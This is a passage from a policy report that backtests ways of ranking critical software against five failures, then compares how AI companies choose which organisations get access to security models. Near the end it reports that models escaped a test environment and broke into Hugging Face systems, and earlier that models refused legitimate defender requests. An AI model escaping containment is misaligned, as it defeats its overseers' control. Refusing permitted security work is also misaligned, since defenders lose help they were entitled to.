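None of today's rankings existed when Heartbleed was disclosed in 2014. OpenSSL would have gained points on the Criticality Score for its age and wide use, but lost points for its small team and neglected bug reports. Its high score today partly reflects the help it received after Heartbleed. Graphs of package collections leave OpenSSL out. The American definition of critical software would have covered it because encryption is a function critical to trust, but NIST didn't write that definition until 2021.

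The best evidence from before Heartbleed is a Google programme that began in October 2013 and paid for security improvements to selected open-source projects. Wheeler and Khakimov reproduce its list as of December 2014, which includes OpenSSL among the essential libraries. Google's original announcement appears to have named OpenSSL too. If so, experts knew that OpenSSL mattered six months before Heartbleed. However, the programme paid people who volunteered improvements and did not send anyone to look for flaws.

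### Log4Shell

Log4j records events in Java programs, such as logins and errors. Starting in 2013, version 2 treated certain text in those records as an instruction. An attacker could type a short string into a chat box or username field, and the server would fetch and run the attacker's code. Frank Nagle, who led the Census of company code, reports in Brookings' *How to prioritize the improvement of open-source software security* that there were over 800,000 attacks in a 72-hour period within days of the first patch.

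Google (2021) counted 35,863 Java packages on Maven Central that were affected by the Log4j flaw as of 16 December, six days after it became public. Paganini (2021), in *More than 35,000 Java packages impacted by Log4j flaw, Google warns*, puts this at 8% of the collection. Wen and Peng (2026), in *Advanced Vulnerability Scanning for Open Source Software*, found that about a third of a week's Log4j downloads, some 4.1 million, still contained vulnerable versions. Many of those downloads probably come from automated builds that nobody has updated, so the figure is a poor guide to how many systems remain exposed.

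Data on recorded use came closest to giving a warning before Log4Shell. In Census II, which used data from 2020, log4j ranked 38th among packages that programs outside the JavaScript collection used directly, and 126th by indirect use. Someone with the money to review 50 packages would have reached log4j only by using the direct-use list. Census II came out only after Log4Shell, but the Linux Foundation (2020) had released a preliminary version in February 2020 that listed ten leading packages outside JavaScript. According to DevClass, the ten included the logging packages slf4j and logback-core, but not log4j.

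Even the rank of 38 may belong to the wrong program. Companies in the Census used version 1 of log4j nearly three times as often as version 2, and version 1 did not have the Log4Shell flaw. Maven Central lists the two under different names, and ecosyste.ms' *Package Usage* identifies the package named just "log4j" as version 1.2. If the Census entry refers to that package, the method identified the right kind of software but a version without the flaw.

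Dependency graphs did not clearly identify log4j as critical before Log4Shell either. Pfeiffer's study, published the same year as Log4Shell, listed the five Maven packages with the highest PageRank, and log4j was not among them, though a list of five is too short to prove much. Ogenrwot and colleagues ranked a log4j package ninth by betweenness, but not until 2025. Graphs were useful for the repair, when Google used one to pick 500 affected packages with some of the highest transitive use, so that maintainers could start with the packages that were delaying fixes in the most other packages.

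Experts had also overlooked log4j. On 11 December 2021, the day after disclosure, *Proposal* (Wheeler, 2021) asked an OpenSSF working group to add log4j to its list of critical projects, arguing that the news coverage alone would justify this. In the replies, the head of a fund that arranges security audits said the fund was already reviewing slf4j with Google's support. That review was a reasonable use of the Census data, but it covered a related library rather than log4j.

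### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools for Linux. In 2022 an attacker using the name Jia Tan and the account JiaT75 began contributing to it. Meanwhile, fake accounts complained that the tired original maintainer could not keep up and needed help. DFRLab's *The 5×5—The XZ Backdoor* (2024) reports that after gaining maintainer access, the attacker replaced the original maintainer's contact details on OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service, with their own. Two versions published in early 2024 contained a backdoor that let the attacker in by changing liblzma, a library that the program accepting remote logins loads on some Linux systems.

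A Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, found the backdoor while investigating slow logins. The Wilson Center's *How to Secure Open Source Software* notes that the bad versions had not reached any production release of Linux. Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-3094* lists the affected version only in a staging area for an unreleased system. The damage was therefore small, but XZ is included in this test because the damage would probably have been much greater if Freund had not investigated.

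A ranking from nine years earlier did include XZ. After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation paid for a census of open-source projects that might need security help. Wheeler and Khakimov started with the packages in the basic installation of the Linux distribution Debian and added others that seemed important. They gave each package points for signs of trouble:

| Sign | Points |
|---|---|
| No contributors in the past 12 months | 5 |
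| One to three contributors | 4 |
| Number of contributors unknown | 2 |
| Four or more known vulnerabilities (fewer earn 1 or 2) | 3 |
| Written mainly in C or C++ | 2 |
| Directly exposed to a network (1 if it only processes data from one) | 2 |
| Could let a local user gain extra rights | 1 |
| Widely installed | 1 |
| No website found | 1 |

*Revisiting the 2015 open source census* (2026), by the founder of the package catalogue Libraries.io, re-examined the census spreadsheet. XZ Utils scored 6 and was on row 254 of 428. The census's data source listed five contributors to XZ in the previous year, so it got no points for a small team, but in practice one person did the work. With a contributor count of one, XZ would have scored 10 under the published weights. The XML parser libxml2 scored 8 and was on row 148, so XZ would have ranked above that row.

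The 2015 index counts a new contributor toward lower risk, while the Criticality Score counts one toward greater importance. Neither formula distinguishes a helpful volunteer from a patient attacker, so Jia Tan's arrival would have made XZ look safer on the 2015 index.

People reading the same data did better than the scores alone. Wheeler and Khakimov reviewed the results by hand and listed about forty projects they considered especially risky. They included XZ, with the comment "Vital, a vulnerability here could be very serious", but did not put it among the eight that worried them most. The list based on the highest scores alone had 18 packages, including `hostname`, a tiny tool that displays a computer's name, but not XZ or OpenSSL.

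Expert judgment later missed the compression library XZ. OpenSSF's *Set of Critical Open Source Projects* (2023), which a working group agreed on less than a year before the XZ backdoor, omits it. The list includes two other compression libraries, zlib and zstd, as well as systemd and OpenSSH, the two programs that connected XZ to remote logins. The group warned that a project might be missing simply because nobody had considered it.

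A dependency graph of a Linux distribution would probably have ranked XZ highly, because basic system software needs it, but no such ranking from before 2024 has been found. The choice of graph matters because OpenSSH's own developers did not use XZ's library, liblzma. Some distributions had modified OpenSSH to work with systemd, which depended on liblzma, so only their versions had the connection.

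### CrowdStrike and Change Healthcare

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that runs in the Windows kernel to watch for attacks. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a faulty file of detection rules. Falcon tried to read data that was not there, Windows crashed, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many computers by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices crashed, under 1% of the total. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

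The share of machines was a poor guide to the harm, because Falcon's customers included airlines, hospitals and banks. The failure was also hard to foresee. Customers who had chosen to delay new versions of Falcon still received the rules file at once, because CrowdStrike treated it as data rather than a new version of the program.

Falcon has no public commits, and no public graph shows who depends on it. The American definition did cover it, because Falcon runs with elevated privileges and NIST had listed endpoint security among its eleven categories three years before the failure. But that category also includes every other antivirus product, so it did not show that a mistake by this supplier could ground airlines.

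Change Healthcare, part of the American company UnitedHealth, passes insurance claims and payments between doctors, pharmacies and insurers. In February 2024 criminals used stolen login details to get in through a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity. They copied data on about 190 million people, then encrypted the company's systems. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 74% reported direct effects on patient care.

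The attackers got in through an ordinary weakness, and thousands of other companies probably had a similar one. Change stood out because so many other organizations could not bill or get paid without it. No package ranking could have shown this, because the dependence lay in contracts. Officials could have listed Change under the confidential American scheme of 2013, but outsiders cannot check whether they did. American health care had no equivalent of DORA's registers of contracts.

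In 2022 the US Justice Department sued to stop UnitedHealth from buying Change, partly because so much of rival insurers' data passed through Change's systems. The department lost. Its lawyers were worried about competition, not outages, but they had identified the concentration that made the attack so damaging. Competition cases may be a useful source for anyone drawing up a list of critical suppliers.

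### The methods compared

The table gives ranks published before each failure where any are known. Otherwise, it gives the result the method would most likely have produced for the software as it was at the time.

| Failure | Activity score | Recorded use | Dependency graph | Legal category | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, 2014 | No score existed; probably middling | No census existed | No rank found; package collections omit OpenSSL | None existed; would meet the 2021 US definition | Probably yes, in Google's 2013 programme |
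| Log4Shell, 2021 | No earlier score found | Partly: 38th or 126th in 2020 data | Not in the top five printed in 2021 | Probably no, though products containing it could qualify | No: proposed the day after disclosure |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | No: row 254 of 428 in the 2015 index | No: the Census omits operating systems | No rank found; probably high within a Linux distribution | No, though products containing it could qualify | Yes in 2015, no in 2023 |
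| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Cannot score closed software | Not covered | Not covered | Yes, but only as a category | No earlier ranking found |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Cannot score closed services | Not covered | Not covered | Unknown: the 2013 list is secret | Partly, in a competition case |

The cases fit the expected division fairly well. Public dependency graphs might identify critical shared components but could not identify dominant suppliers. The American definition would include privileged products such as Falcon but miss a compression library. Activity measures did worst on XZ, although not in the expected way, since the project looked staffed rather than neglected.

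The table also suggests that choosing which software to examine matters as much as the formula. *Revisiting the 2015 open source census* notes that two of the decade's worst Linux flaws were in sudo and polkit, which control who may act as an administrator. Neither was among the 428 packages, so changing the weights could not have flagged them. Experts also leave out important packages, and the easiest improvement may be to combine the candidate lists of several methods before ranking the software.

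### Why five cases prove little

These five cases are famous because they went badly, and anyone who picks them already knows how they ended. In hindsight, it is easy to see that XZ depended on an exhausted volunteer and that the library reached remote logins. Hundreds of other libraries probably also depended on an exhausted volunteer in 2023, and most of those libraries caused no trouble.

Lists also come to include software that has already failed. OpenSSF's working group accepted heavy news coverage of an attack as one reason to consider a project, and its 2023 set includes log4j. It also includes the small JavaScript packages coa, rc and UA-Parser-JS, which attackers had hijacked in 2021. Adding them was sensible, but testing the 2023 set against the failures of 2021 will make the selection method look better than it is.

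With so few cases, changing one can change the conclusion. Replacing Log4Shell with the sudo flaw would remove the only failure for which recorded use did reasonably well. All five failures also happened before AI models could find serious flaws cheaply and in large numbers. If attackers now search software they once ignored as too obscure, future failures could be quite different.

The five cases also include only projects that failed, so they cannot show how many highly ranked projects never failed. A method that ranked every project highly would pass all five tests.

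### Precision and recall

Two standard measures deal with that problem. Suppose a method produces a list $L_k$ of the $k$ projects it ranks highest, and $F$ is the set of all software that failed seriously in some later period. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|L_k \cap F|}{k} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|L_k \cap F|}{|F|}$$

Precision is the share of listed projects that later fail, and recall is the share of failed projects that were on the list. Suppose a company can help 200 projects out of 100,000, and 50 of the 100,000 later fail seriously. If 20 of those 50 were on its list, precision is 10% and recall is 40%. Precision is low partly because only 50 projects failed, so even a perfect list of 200 could reach only 25%. A random list of 200 would contain 0.1 failures on average.

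Lengthening the list can raise recall and usually lowers precision. Wheeler and Khakimov favoured recall because they wanted above all not to miss a project that needed help, and they accepted false alarms because people would review the list. This approach is less attractive when each false alarm uses up scarce expert time.

The 2015 census allows a rough calculation of recall. *Revisiting the 2015 open source census* discusses six later failures in detail: rsync on row 12, zlib on row 51, XZ on row 254, and sudo, polkit and log4j, which were not on the list. A funder who helped the top 50 packages would have reached one of the six. Helping the top 51 would have reached two, and helping all 428 would have reached three. A knowledgeable reader chose these six as worth discussing, so the true recall could be higher or lower. Nobody has counted how many of the top 50 stayed out of trouble,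 so the precision is unknown.

Both measures also test something slightly different from criticality, because they depend on whether the software actually failed. A ranking can correctly put a well-defended program first even if it never fails, and precision will count that as a mistake. Recall treats a small failure like a catastrophe. It would be fairer to weight each failure $i$ by its harm $h_i$:

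$$\text{harm-weighted recall} = \frac{\sum_{i \in L_k \cap F} h_i}{\sum_{i \in F} h_i}$$

If nine failures cost €1 million each and a tenth cost €100 million, a list that covers only the tenth has an ordinary recall of 10% and a harm-weighted recall of 92%. However, harm is hard to estimate. Figures exist for the CrowdStrike outage, but hardly anyone has tried to estimate the cost of the thousands of smaller failures.

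### How a proper backtest would work

A backtest applies a method to old data and checks its predictions against what happened next. No published backtest appears to exist for the Criticality Score, the Census or any of the dependency-graph rankings. The review of the 2015 census comes closest, but it follows only a few well-known projects, not every project in the census.

A researcher would choose a cutoff date, say 1 January 2022, and rebuild each ranking using only data that existed then. This is feasible for open-source software, since commits and package releases are dated. The researcher would then set the list length to match the help available and define failure before looking at the results. Every method should be tested on the same candidates, including closed products, so that a method that cannot rank them loses recall. Including a simple comparison, such as a ranking by downloads,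 would help, because a complicated method that cannot beat it is not worth using. Repeating the test with other cutoff dates would show how much of the result was luck.

The obvious record of failures is the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities that the American cybersecurity agency CISA has kept since 2021. It lists flaws that attackers have used, so it leaves out the many that never mattered. But it covers only two of the five incidents here, Heartbleed and Log4Shell. CrowdStrike's outage involved no attacker, the criminals entered Change with stolen passwords, and there is no evidence that anyone used the XZ backdoor. Testing the methods against the catalogue alone would therefore favour those that find often-attacked products and would overlook suppliers whose own mistakes stop their customers' work.

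CISA added Heartbleed to the catalogue in 2022, eight years after attackers could first use it, so the researcher would need the date of first exploitation, not the listing date. The catalogue also names products, while most rankings cover packages, so someone would have to work out which component each flaw was in. An exploited library might appear once or under several of the products that contain it.

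Counts of all known vulnerabilities are easier to get but are a worse test. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (2025) sorted Java packages into four groups by number of dependents and found slightly more vulnerabilities in the groups with more dependents. Those packages may be riskier, or researchers may inspect them more closely. Wheeler and Khakimov had the same problem with their index, and used past vulnerabilities mainly as a sign that a program was exposed to attack.

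Help that prevents flaws would distort even a careful backtest. The XML parser Expat was on row 1 of the 2015 census, and its maintenance seemed to have stopped. It received funding as a result and is now actively maintained. If that work had prevented every later flaw, a backtest would count Expat as a false alarm. Researchers could partly correct for this by comparing projects just above a funding cutoff with similar ones just below it, if funders publish the ranks they used and the projects they turned down.

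## Choices made by AI companies

Experts flagged XZ in 2015 but missed it in 2023. Since April 2026, the most influential experts have worked at AI companies, which decide which organisations may use the strongest security models and on what terms. The companies' lists of approved organisations are evidence of which software is critical, because the people who wrote them knew what the models could do to different kinds of software. The lists are weaker evidence about any single organisation. A listed organisation probably has important software, but it also needs engineers who can use the model, well-secured systems and a wish to join. An organisation may therefore be missing for reasons unrelated to how much harm its failure would cause.

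### Project Glasswing's first members

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven outside partners. Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft make operating systems or run large clouds. Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA supply chips, network equipment and related software. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, JPMorganChase is a bank, and the Linux Foundation hosts open-source projects. Anthropic also gave more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software infrastructure access, but did not name them.

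Anthropic published the members' task and the money involved, and promised to report on the results within 90 days. It did not define critical software or explain why it chose these companies over their rivals. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme, Claude for Open Source, but the announcement gave companies that felt overlooked no way to apply. That probably explains some of the lobbying that followed.

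Anthropic gave no breakdown of the credits, worth up to $100 million, but an even split among the roughly 50 members would give each about $2 million. Of the $4 million in donations, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts log4j among many other projects. Alpha-Omega began its own selection with public rankings, so these may have influenced part of the donations. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell what influenced the allocation of the credits, which were worth up to 25 times as much as the donations.

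Most of Anthropic's named partners make products in the eleven categories of the American critical software definition, such as operating systems, browsers and network protection. Only three of them, Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, are on the DORA list of suppliers critical to European finance. European supervisors left CrowdStrike off that list, but Anthropic included it from the start, though by then its 2024 outage had made it an easy choice. None of the eleven partners resembled Change Healthcare, a company that few people outside its industry had heard of before it failed.

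Anthropic let members choose some of the software that the model would examine. They could scan their own code and the open-source code they relied on, so a bank might check an obscure library in its payment system that no ranking had included. This is a strength, because members know their private dependencies, which public graphs do not include. But the final choice of software therefore depended on dozens of separate decisions that members had no duty to publish.

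### The estimate of 100 million people

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that power, water, health care, communications and hardware had not been well represented in the first group. Many of the new members were vendors whose code other organisations rely on. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

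Anthropic also wrote that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Both claims concern criticality itself. Counting people instead of machines would have better captured the harm from the CrowdStrike outage, which crashed only a small share of Windows devices. Change Healthcare would also have met the 100 million threshold, judging by the number of people whose data its attackers copied.

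The word "affect" could cover 100 million people who cannot stream music for an evening or 100 million who cannot withdraw money for a week. Anthropic added that the consequences for global and national security would be important, which narrows the meaning but gives no way to measure it. A count of people also favours international companies. The operator of a power grid in a country of ten million could not reach 100 million unless the blackout spread abroad, even if every hospital in the country depended on the grid.

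The estimate applied to most members but not all, so it cannot have been a strict threshold. It seems more like a description of a group Anthropic had already chosen in some other way. Anthropic did not publish how it calculated the figure, the estimates for individual members, or how many members fell below it. It had worked with the US government, the security industry and open-source maintainers before the expansion, but it did not mention anyone outside the company checking the estimates.

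Anthropic has nothing like DORA's registers of contracts, so it matters where its numbers come from. To estimate how many people rely on a billing company, Anthropic's staff would need to know who the company's customers are and how easily they could switch. The most convenient source is the company itself, which benefits from a high estimate.

The estimate also applies to a whole organisation rather than to each piece of software. Suppose a company sells a payroll program that pays 120 million workers, along with 30 small tools that have 10,000 users each. The payroll program puts the company over the threshold, and its engineers could then use the model on any of the small tools. Suppose the payroll program also contains the little-known image library from the earlier examples. Someone who took over that library could reach the same 120 million workers, but its unpaid maintainer is not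 an organisation Anthropic would think to invite.

Applying the estimate to components would cause the opposite problem, because almost every basic package in a popular phone's operating system reaches more than 100 million people. Hundreds of packages would pass, and nobody could tell from the figure which to help first. Anyone ranking components would also have to estimate how bad a failure would be.

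### From invitation to application

On 6 October Anthropic moved from inviting organisations to letting them apply. Its Cyber Verification Program, which had offered a single level of reduced restrictions, now has three tiers, all of which include the Mythos models. Anthropic sets these conditions:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
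| Applicants | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Evidence | Proof of identity and a description of the work | Also proof of testing experience | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Security | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced weekly | Also phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, background checks | Also single sign-on and malware protection |
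| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |

The evidence that Anthropic requires for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. A company's own testing team must show that the company has a security programme. A recognised certificate or a year-old scheme that pays outsiders for bug reports is enough. The team must also name its leader, confirm that someone with authority approves every test, and provide proof of skill, such as testers' qualifications. An established testing firm may need only one piece of evidence, such as a recent credit in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check independently, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

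Almost none of this concerns how much harm would follow if the applicant's software failed. For example, a water company that serves five million people and has two security staff would normally get Defense Access, while a ten-person testing firm that makes no software could get Red Team Access. Anthropic states that running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for Specialized Access, and that Defense Access suits most such operators.

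This is a sensible way to prevent misuse. The water company's staff need to find and repair flaws, which Defense Access covers. They have little use for a model that will write attacks on power grids, but it would be very useful to a thief who stole their passwords. The tiers therefore reflect how much risk Anthropic is willing to take with each applicant, not how important the applicant is.

Criticality still matters in the top tier, Specialized Access, which is for teams that test systemically important infrastructure. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. Existing Glasswing members also moved to this tier, and Anthropic did not mention a new review for them in its notice. An organisation that Anthropic picked privately in April may therefore have access without providing the evidence that a similar organisation now needs.

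The change helped small applicants more than the tier names suggest. In June only about 200 organisations could use a Mythos model. From October a volunteer with a paid plan, a passport and a phone camera could apply for access and expect an answer in days. Some organisations that will never apply can also benefit, because Anthropic lets approved security firms use the model for customers if it has approved each service separately. A hospital without a security team could hire such a firm, which would give it only results that the firm's staff had reviewed. The help the hospital received would depend on what it could pay, regardless of its importance.

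Rejected applicants must wait seven days to reapply, ideally with stronger evidence, and can meanwhile keep using any lower tier Anthropic has approved. Under the published rules, Anthropic emails its decision but does not have to give reasons, and applicants have no appeal outside the company. Anthropic also decides what counts as a breach that justifies narrowing or withdrawing access. Under DORA, by contrast, suppliers get both a hearing and an appeal.

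### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI judged the same risk differently. It had started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February, and a week after the Glasswing launch it planned to extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams who passed identity checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with the roughly 40 organisations that Anthropic was admitting. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described the approach as an "identity and trust-based framework".

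OpenAI gave some weight to criticality in that May release by first offering GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders responsible for critical infrastructure. But the model differed from the ordinary GPT-5.5 mainly in being less likely to refuse security work. OpenAI did not expect it to be much more capable, so most defenders could do without it.

In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, partly in response to defenders' complaints. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many had found the leading models refused legitimate requests. Daybreak Blue covers defensive tasks such as reviewing code and checking reported flaws, and individuals can apply for it. Daybreak Red covers authorised attacks and advanced vulnerability research, and only organisations can apply, although some individuals have access as exceptions.

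According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, companies begin the review by filling out a form. An outside service then verifies the business's identity, and OpenAI staff decide whether the company is eligible and suitable. They consider identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The maintainer of a widely used library could make a good case on the last factor, but OpenAI does not publish how much weight it gives this factor.

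Since 5 November, Daybreak Red customers have needed a separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's strongest security model. OpenAI released it to a limited number of them, with extra identity and account security requirements (CyberScoop, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance*, 2026). The company planned to include all Red customers within weeks, but the separate approval was still in place at the end of November. On 1 December it added access through Amazon's cloud, which also requires OpenAI's approval.

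By then OpenAI was in one respect stricter with volunteers than Anthropic. OpenAI's flagship general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps its standard restrictions for Daybreak Blue users and relaxes them only for Daybreak Red users. A maintainer who applies alone can get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and some older models. Anthropic's lowest tier gives the same maintainer relaxed restrictions on its strongest model, Mythos 5.2.

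OpenAI has been clearest about whose protection comes first in its subsidies. On 3 September it committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support, which it aims to use up within six months. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to operators of essential services such as water and electricity, along with local governments, community banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and others with small security budgets. A community bank serves far fewer than 100 million people, so the subsidies favour vulnerable organisations, whereas Anthropic's June expansion favoured those with wide reach. Both companies say they are protecting what matters most.

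OpenAI's $1 billion is probably worth less than it sounds, because a large part of it is access to the company's own products, which presumably costs less to provide than the stated value. Applicants for the credits say what their organisation protects and how the access would help, which is close to asking them to argue that they are critical. OpenAI states in *Apply for Daybreak access credits* that expressing interest guarantees neither eligibility nor funding. It has not published how it compares applicants' answers.

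Some of the support does not require comparing organisations. OpenAI is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a US body that provides security help to thousands of public organisations, including utilities, hospitals and schools. Such a body already knows its members and can find those that would never apply. OpenAI has almost entirely dropped selection for government bodies and offers every verified one Daybreak Blue at half price.

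### Google's Fairwind Program

Google has named its priority groups more plainly than other AI companies but has published the least about how it chooses within them. When it restricted a security model to governments and trusted partners in July, it published no selection criteria, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). In September it launched the Fairwind Program, which offers a newer model together with CodeMender, a tool that finds flaws and writes fixes. By November vetted members could also use Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's strongest general models, without its usual security restrictions.

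In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026), Four Flynn, Google's vice president for security and privacy, puts three groups first: governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, and "core technology platforms" whose security protects millions of users downstream. The last group is closer to the idea behind a dependency graph than anything in Anthropic's or OpenAI's tiers, because it gives priority to software that other people build on. But Flynn gives no threshold for "core" and does not mention individual maintainers.

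Applicants who are Google Cloud customers contact their account team, and other organisations are directed to the page for new customers. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* mentions background checks on an applicant's security history and ethical record. It promises a response to partners "who meet our criteria" but does not list the criteria.

The three programmes compare as follows in early December 2026:

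| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to individuals | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue | No published route |
| Main checks | Identity, security controls, testing experience | Identity, risk, intended use, benefit to others' security | Security history and ethical record |
| Where criticality counts | Specialized Access, and earlier invitations to Glasswing | Priority for subsidised access | Priority groups |
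| Published scale | About 200 organisations in Glasswing by June | 2,000 organisations and workspaces by September | More than 650 partners by September |

The scale figures are not directly comparable, because one company may have several workspaces and the programmes gave access to different models. They still show how much the companies differed on how many defenders they could safely admit.

### Reasons for letting companies choose

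All three companies cite the need to act quickly. Google calls the early period an "adaptation window", and OpenAI writes of a defender's window that will close. Anthropic predicted in June that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards. If so, a careful public process could have finished too late. The European authorities took about ten months from the start of DORA to publish their first list. At that pace, a process begun in April 2026 would have produced a list in February 2027.

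This is a good argument for acting quickly in April, but it doesn't justify keeping the selection method secret. Anthropic could have published its criteria when it announced the members. By December the programmes had been running for months, so lack of time no longer explains why outsiders can't see how the companies choose between applicants.

The companies also have technical knowledge that others lack. Before release, only the developer has tested a new model thoroughly enough to know which flaws it finds and which requests are dangerous. After release, the developer can watch for misuse, and Anthropic requires members to let it retain data for this purpose, with some exceptions. This knowledge qualifies a company to judge who can use a model safely, but it helps little in judging whose failure would stop hospitals from being paid, which a health regulator or an insurer would know better.

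The strongest reason to restrict access is the risk of misuse. When a model writes an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, attackers could use the same exploit, so each new member adds some risk of theft or abuse. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber partly on a simulation of an earlier incident in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code.

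Restrictions against misuse disadvantage fragile projects. Organisations with background checks, managed devices and certified testers pass most easily, but they are also the most able to protect themselves. A volunteer or small water company has fewer defences, which makes it a riskier user but also means it needs more help. AI companies can get round this by giving such projects results instead of access to the tools. Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and OpenAI helps fund Patch the Planet, in which security firms help maintainers deal with flaws that AI tools have found, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

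### Commercial interest and large customers

The companies that choose the defenders also want them as customers. OpenAI sees security as an important way to sell more to large businesses, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). In 2026 it hired a chief revenue officer from the security software industry. The research firm Gartner expected worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity to nearly double in a year, to $51.3 billion. Three of Anthropic's eleven launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also run cloud services that sell its models.

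The biggest customers often do run the most critical software, so none of this proves bias. To test for it, outsiders would need to see how the companies treated important organisations that buy nothing and unimportant ones that buy a lot, but they cannot identify these cases without knowing who applied. Under OpenAI's rules, a purchase alone does not guarantee access, though being a customer could still be necessary. Google sends applicants through its cloud sales channel, and Anthropic's verification programme excludes its free plan.

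OpenAI's December offer with Amazon has a similar limit. It gives customers in essential services $50,000 each in credits, up to a total of $25 million, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026). That is enough for 500 organisations, but only if they already use Amazon's cloud or are willing to start. The credits expire at the end of March 2027, so recipients that come to rely on the models will have to pay after that.

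Selecting which defenders get access can also change competition between them. Shares in seven security companies fell by 5% to 11% after news of Mythos leaked in March, as investors worried that such models would replace their products, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*. Weeks later, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were the only two of the seven that Anthropic named as launch partners, though the other five may have been among its unnamed members. Either way, a place on the list had commercial value for a security vendor, apart from any flaws it helped to fix.

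Members may also have to share their data. In late October OpenAI told users that it would use Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if users had opted out. Some feared that they would be training a competitor. OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, then told CyberScoop that users could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. This explanation is plausible because the programme handles risky requests, but defenders who disliked the terms had few comparable models to switch to.

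Another common objection is that vetting favours organisations with large budgets. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that vetted access protects companies that can afford demanding compliance contracts, while the open-source projects behind their products lack the money for them. The objection applies to Glasswing in April and to the highest tiers now. It applies less well to Defense Access and Daybreak Blue, because a volunteer can apply for both, and OpenAI lists maintainers among those it prioritises for subsidies. The harder problem for maintainers is the time it takes to deal with what the models find.

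### Undisclosed members and shared findings

Most of Glasswing's members remain publicly unknown. Anthropic did not name the 150 organisations it added in June, and CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* identified only two of them, the cloud security company Netskope and the data management company Rubrik, through unnamed sources. Some members feared that attackers would target them if their participation were known.

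Keeping the list secret makes Anthropic's judgment almost impossible to test. Outsiders cannot calculate the list's precision or recall, and if a serious failure occurs in 2027, they may not learn whether Anthropic had given the supplier early access. Maintainers also cannot tell whether any member has already scanned their code.

Anthropic's original terms also required partners to keep their findings about software flaws within the programme. According to Anthropic, members had asked for confidentiality because they worried about exposing sensitive findings. But the rule increased both the value of being on the list and the danger of being left off it. A bank might learn of a weakness in a product that hundreds of smaller banks also used, and its agreement with Anthropic could stop it from warning them.

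In May 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Gottheimer argued that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks. He encouraged OpenAI and other competitors to take the same position. Other critics had complained that the contractual restriction put smaller organisations at a disadvantage.

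Anthropic changed the terms that month. Partners could now disclose that they belonged to Glasswing and share findings, tools and code with regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers or the public, as long as they allowed time for patches and withheld details that would help attackers. Quartz reported that partners had begun receiving the new terms the week before, so the letter probably did not cause the change, although earlier pressure may have. Anthropic said it made the change because the programme had matured. By then, large American banks were passing findings to community and regional banks that did not have their own access.

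The new terms permit sharing but do not require it. A member that finds a flaw in a common component still decides whether to warn other users, including its competitors, and may prefer to repair its own copy and say nothing. A maintainer cannot fix the original until somebody reports the flaw.

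## Choices made by governments about early access

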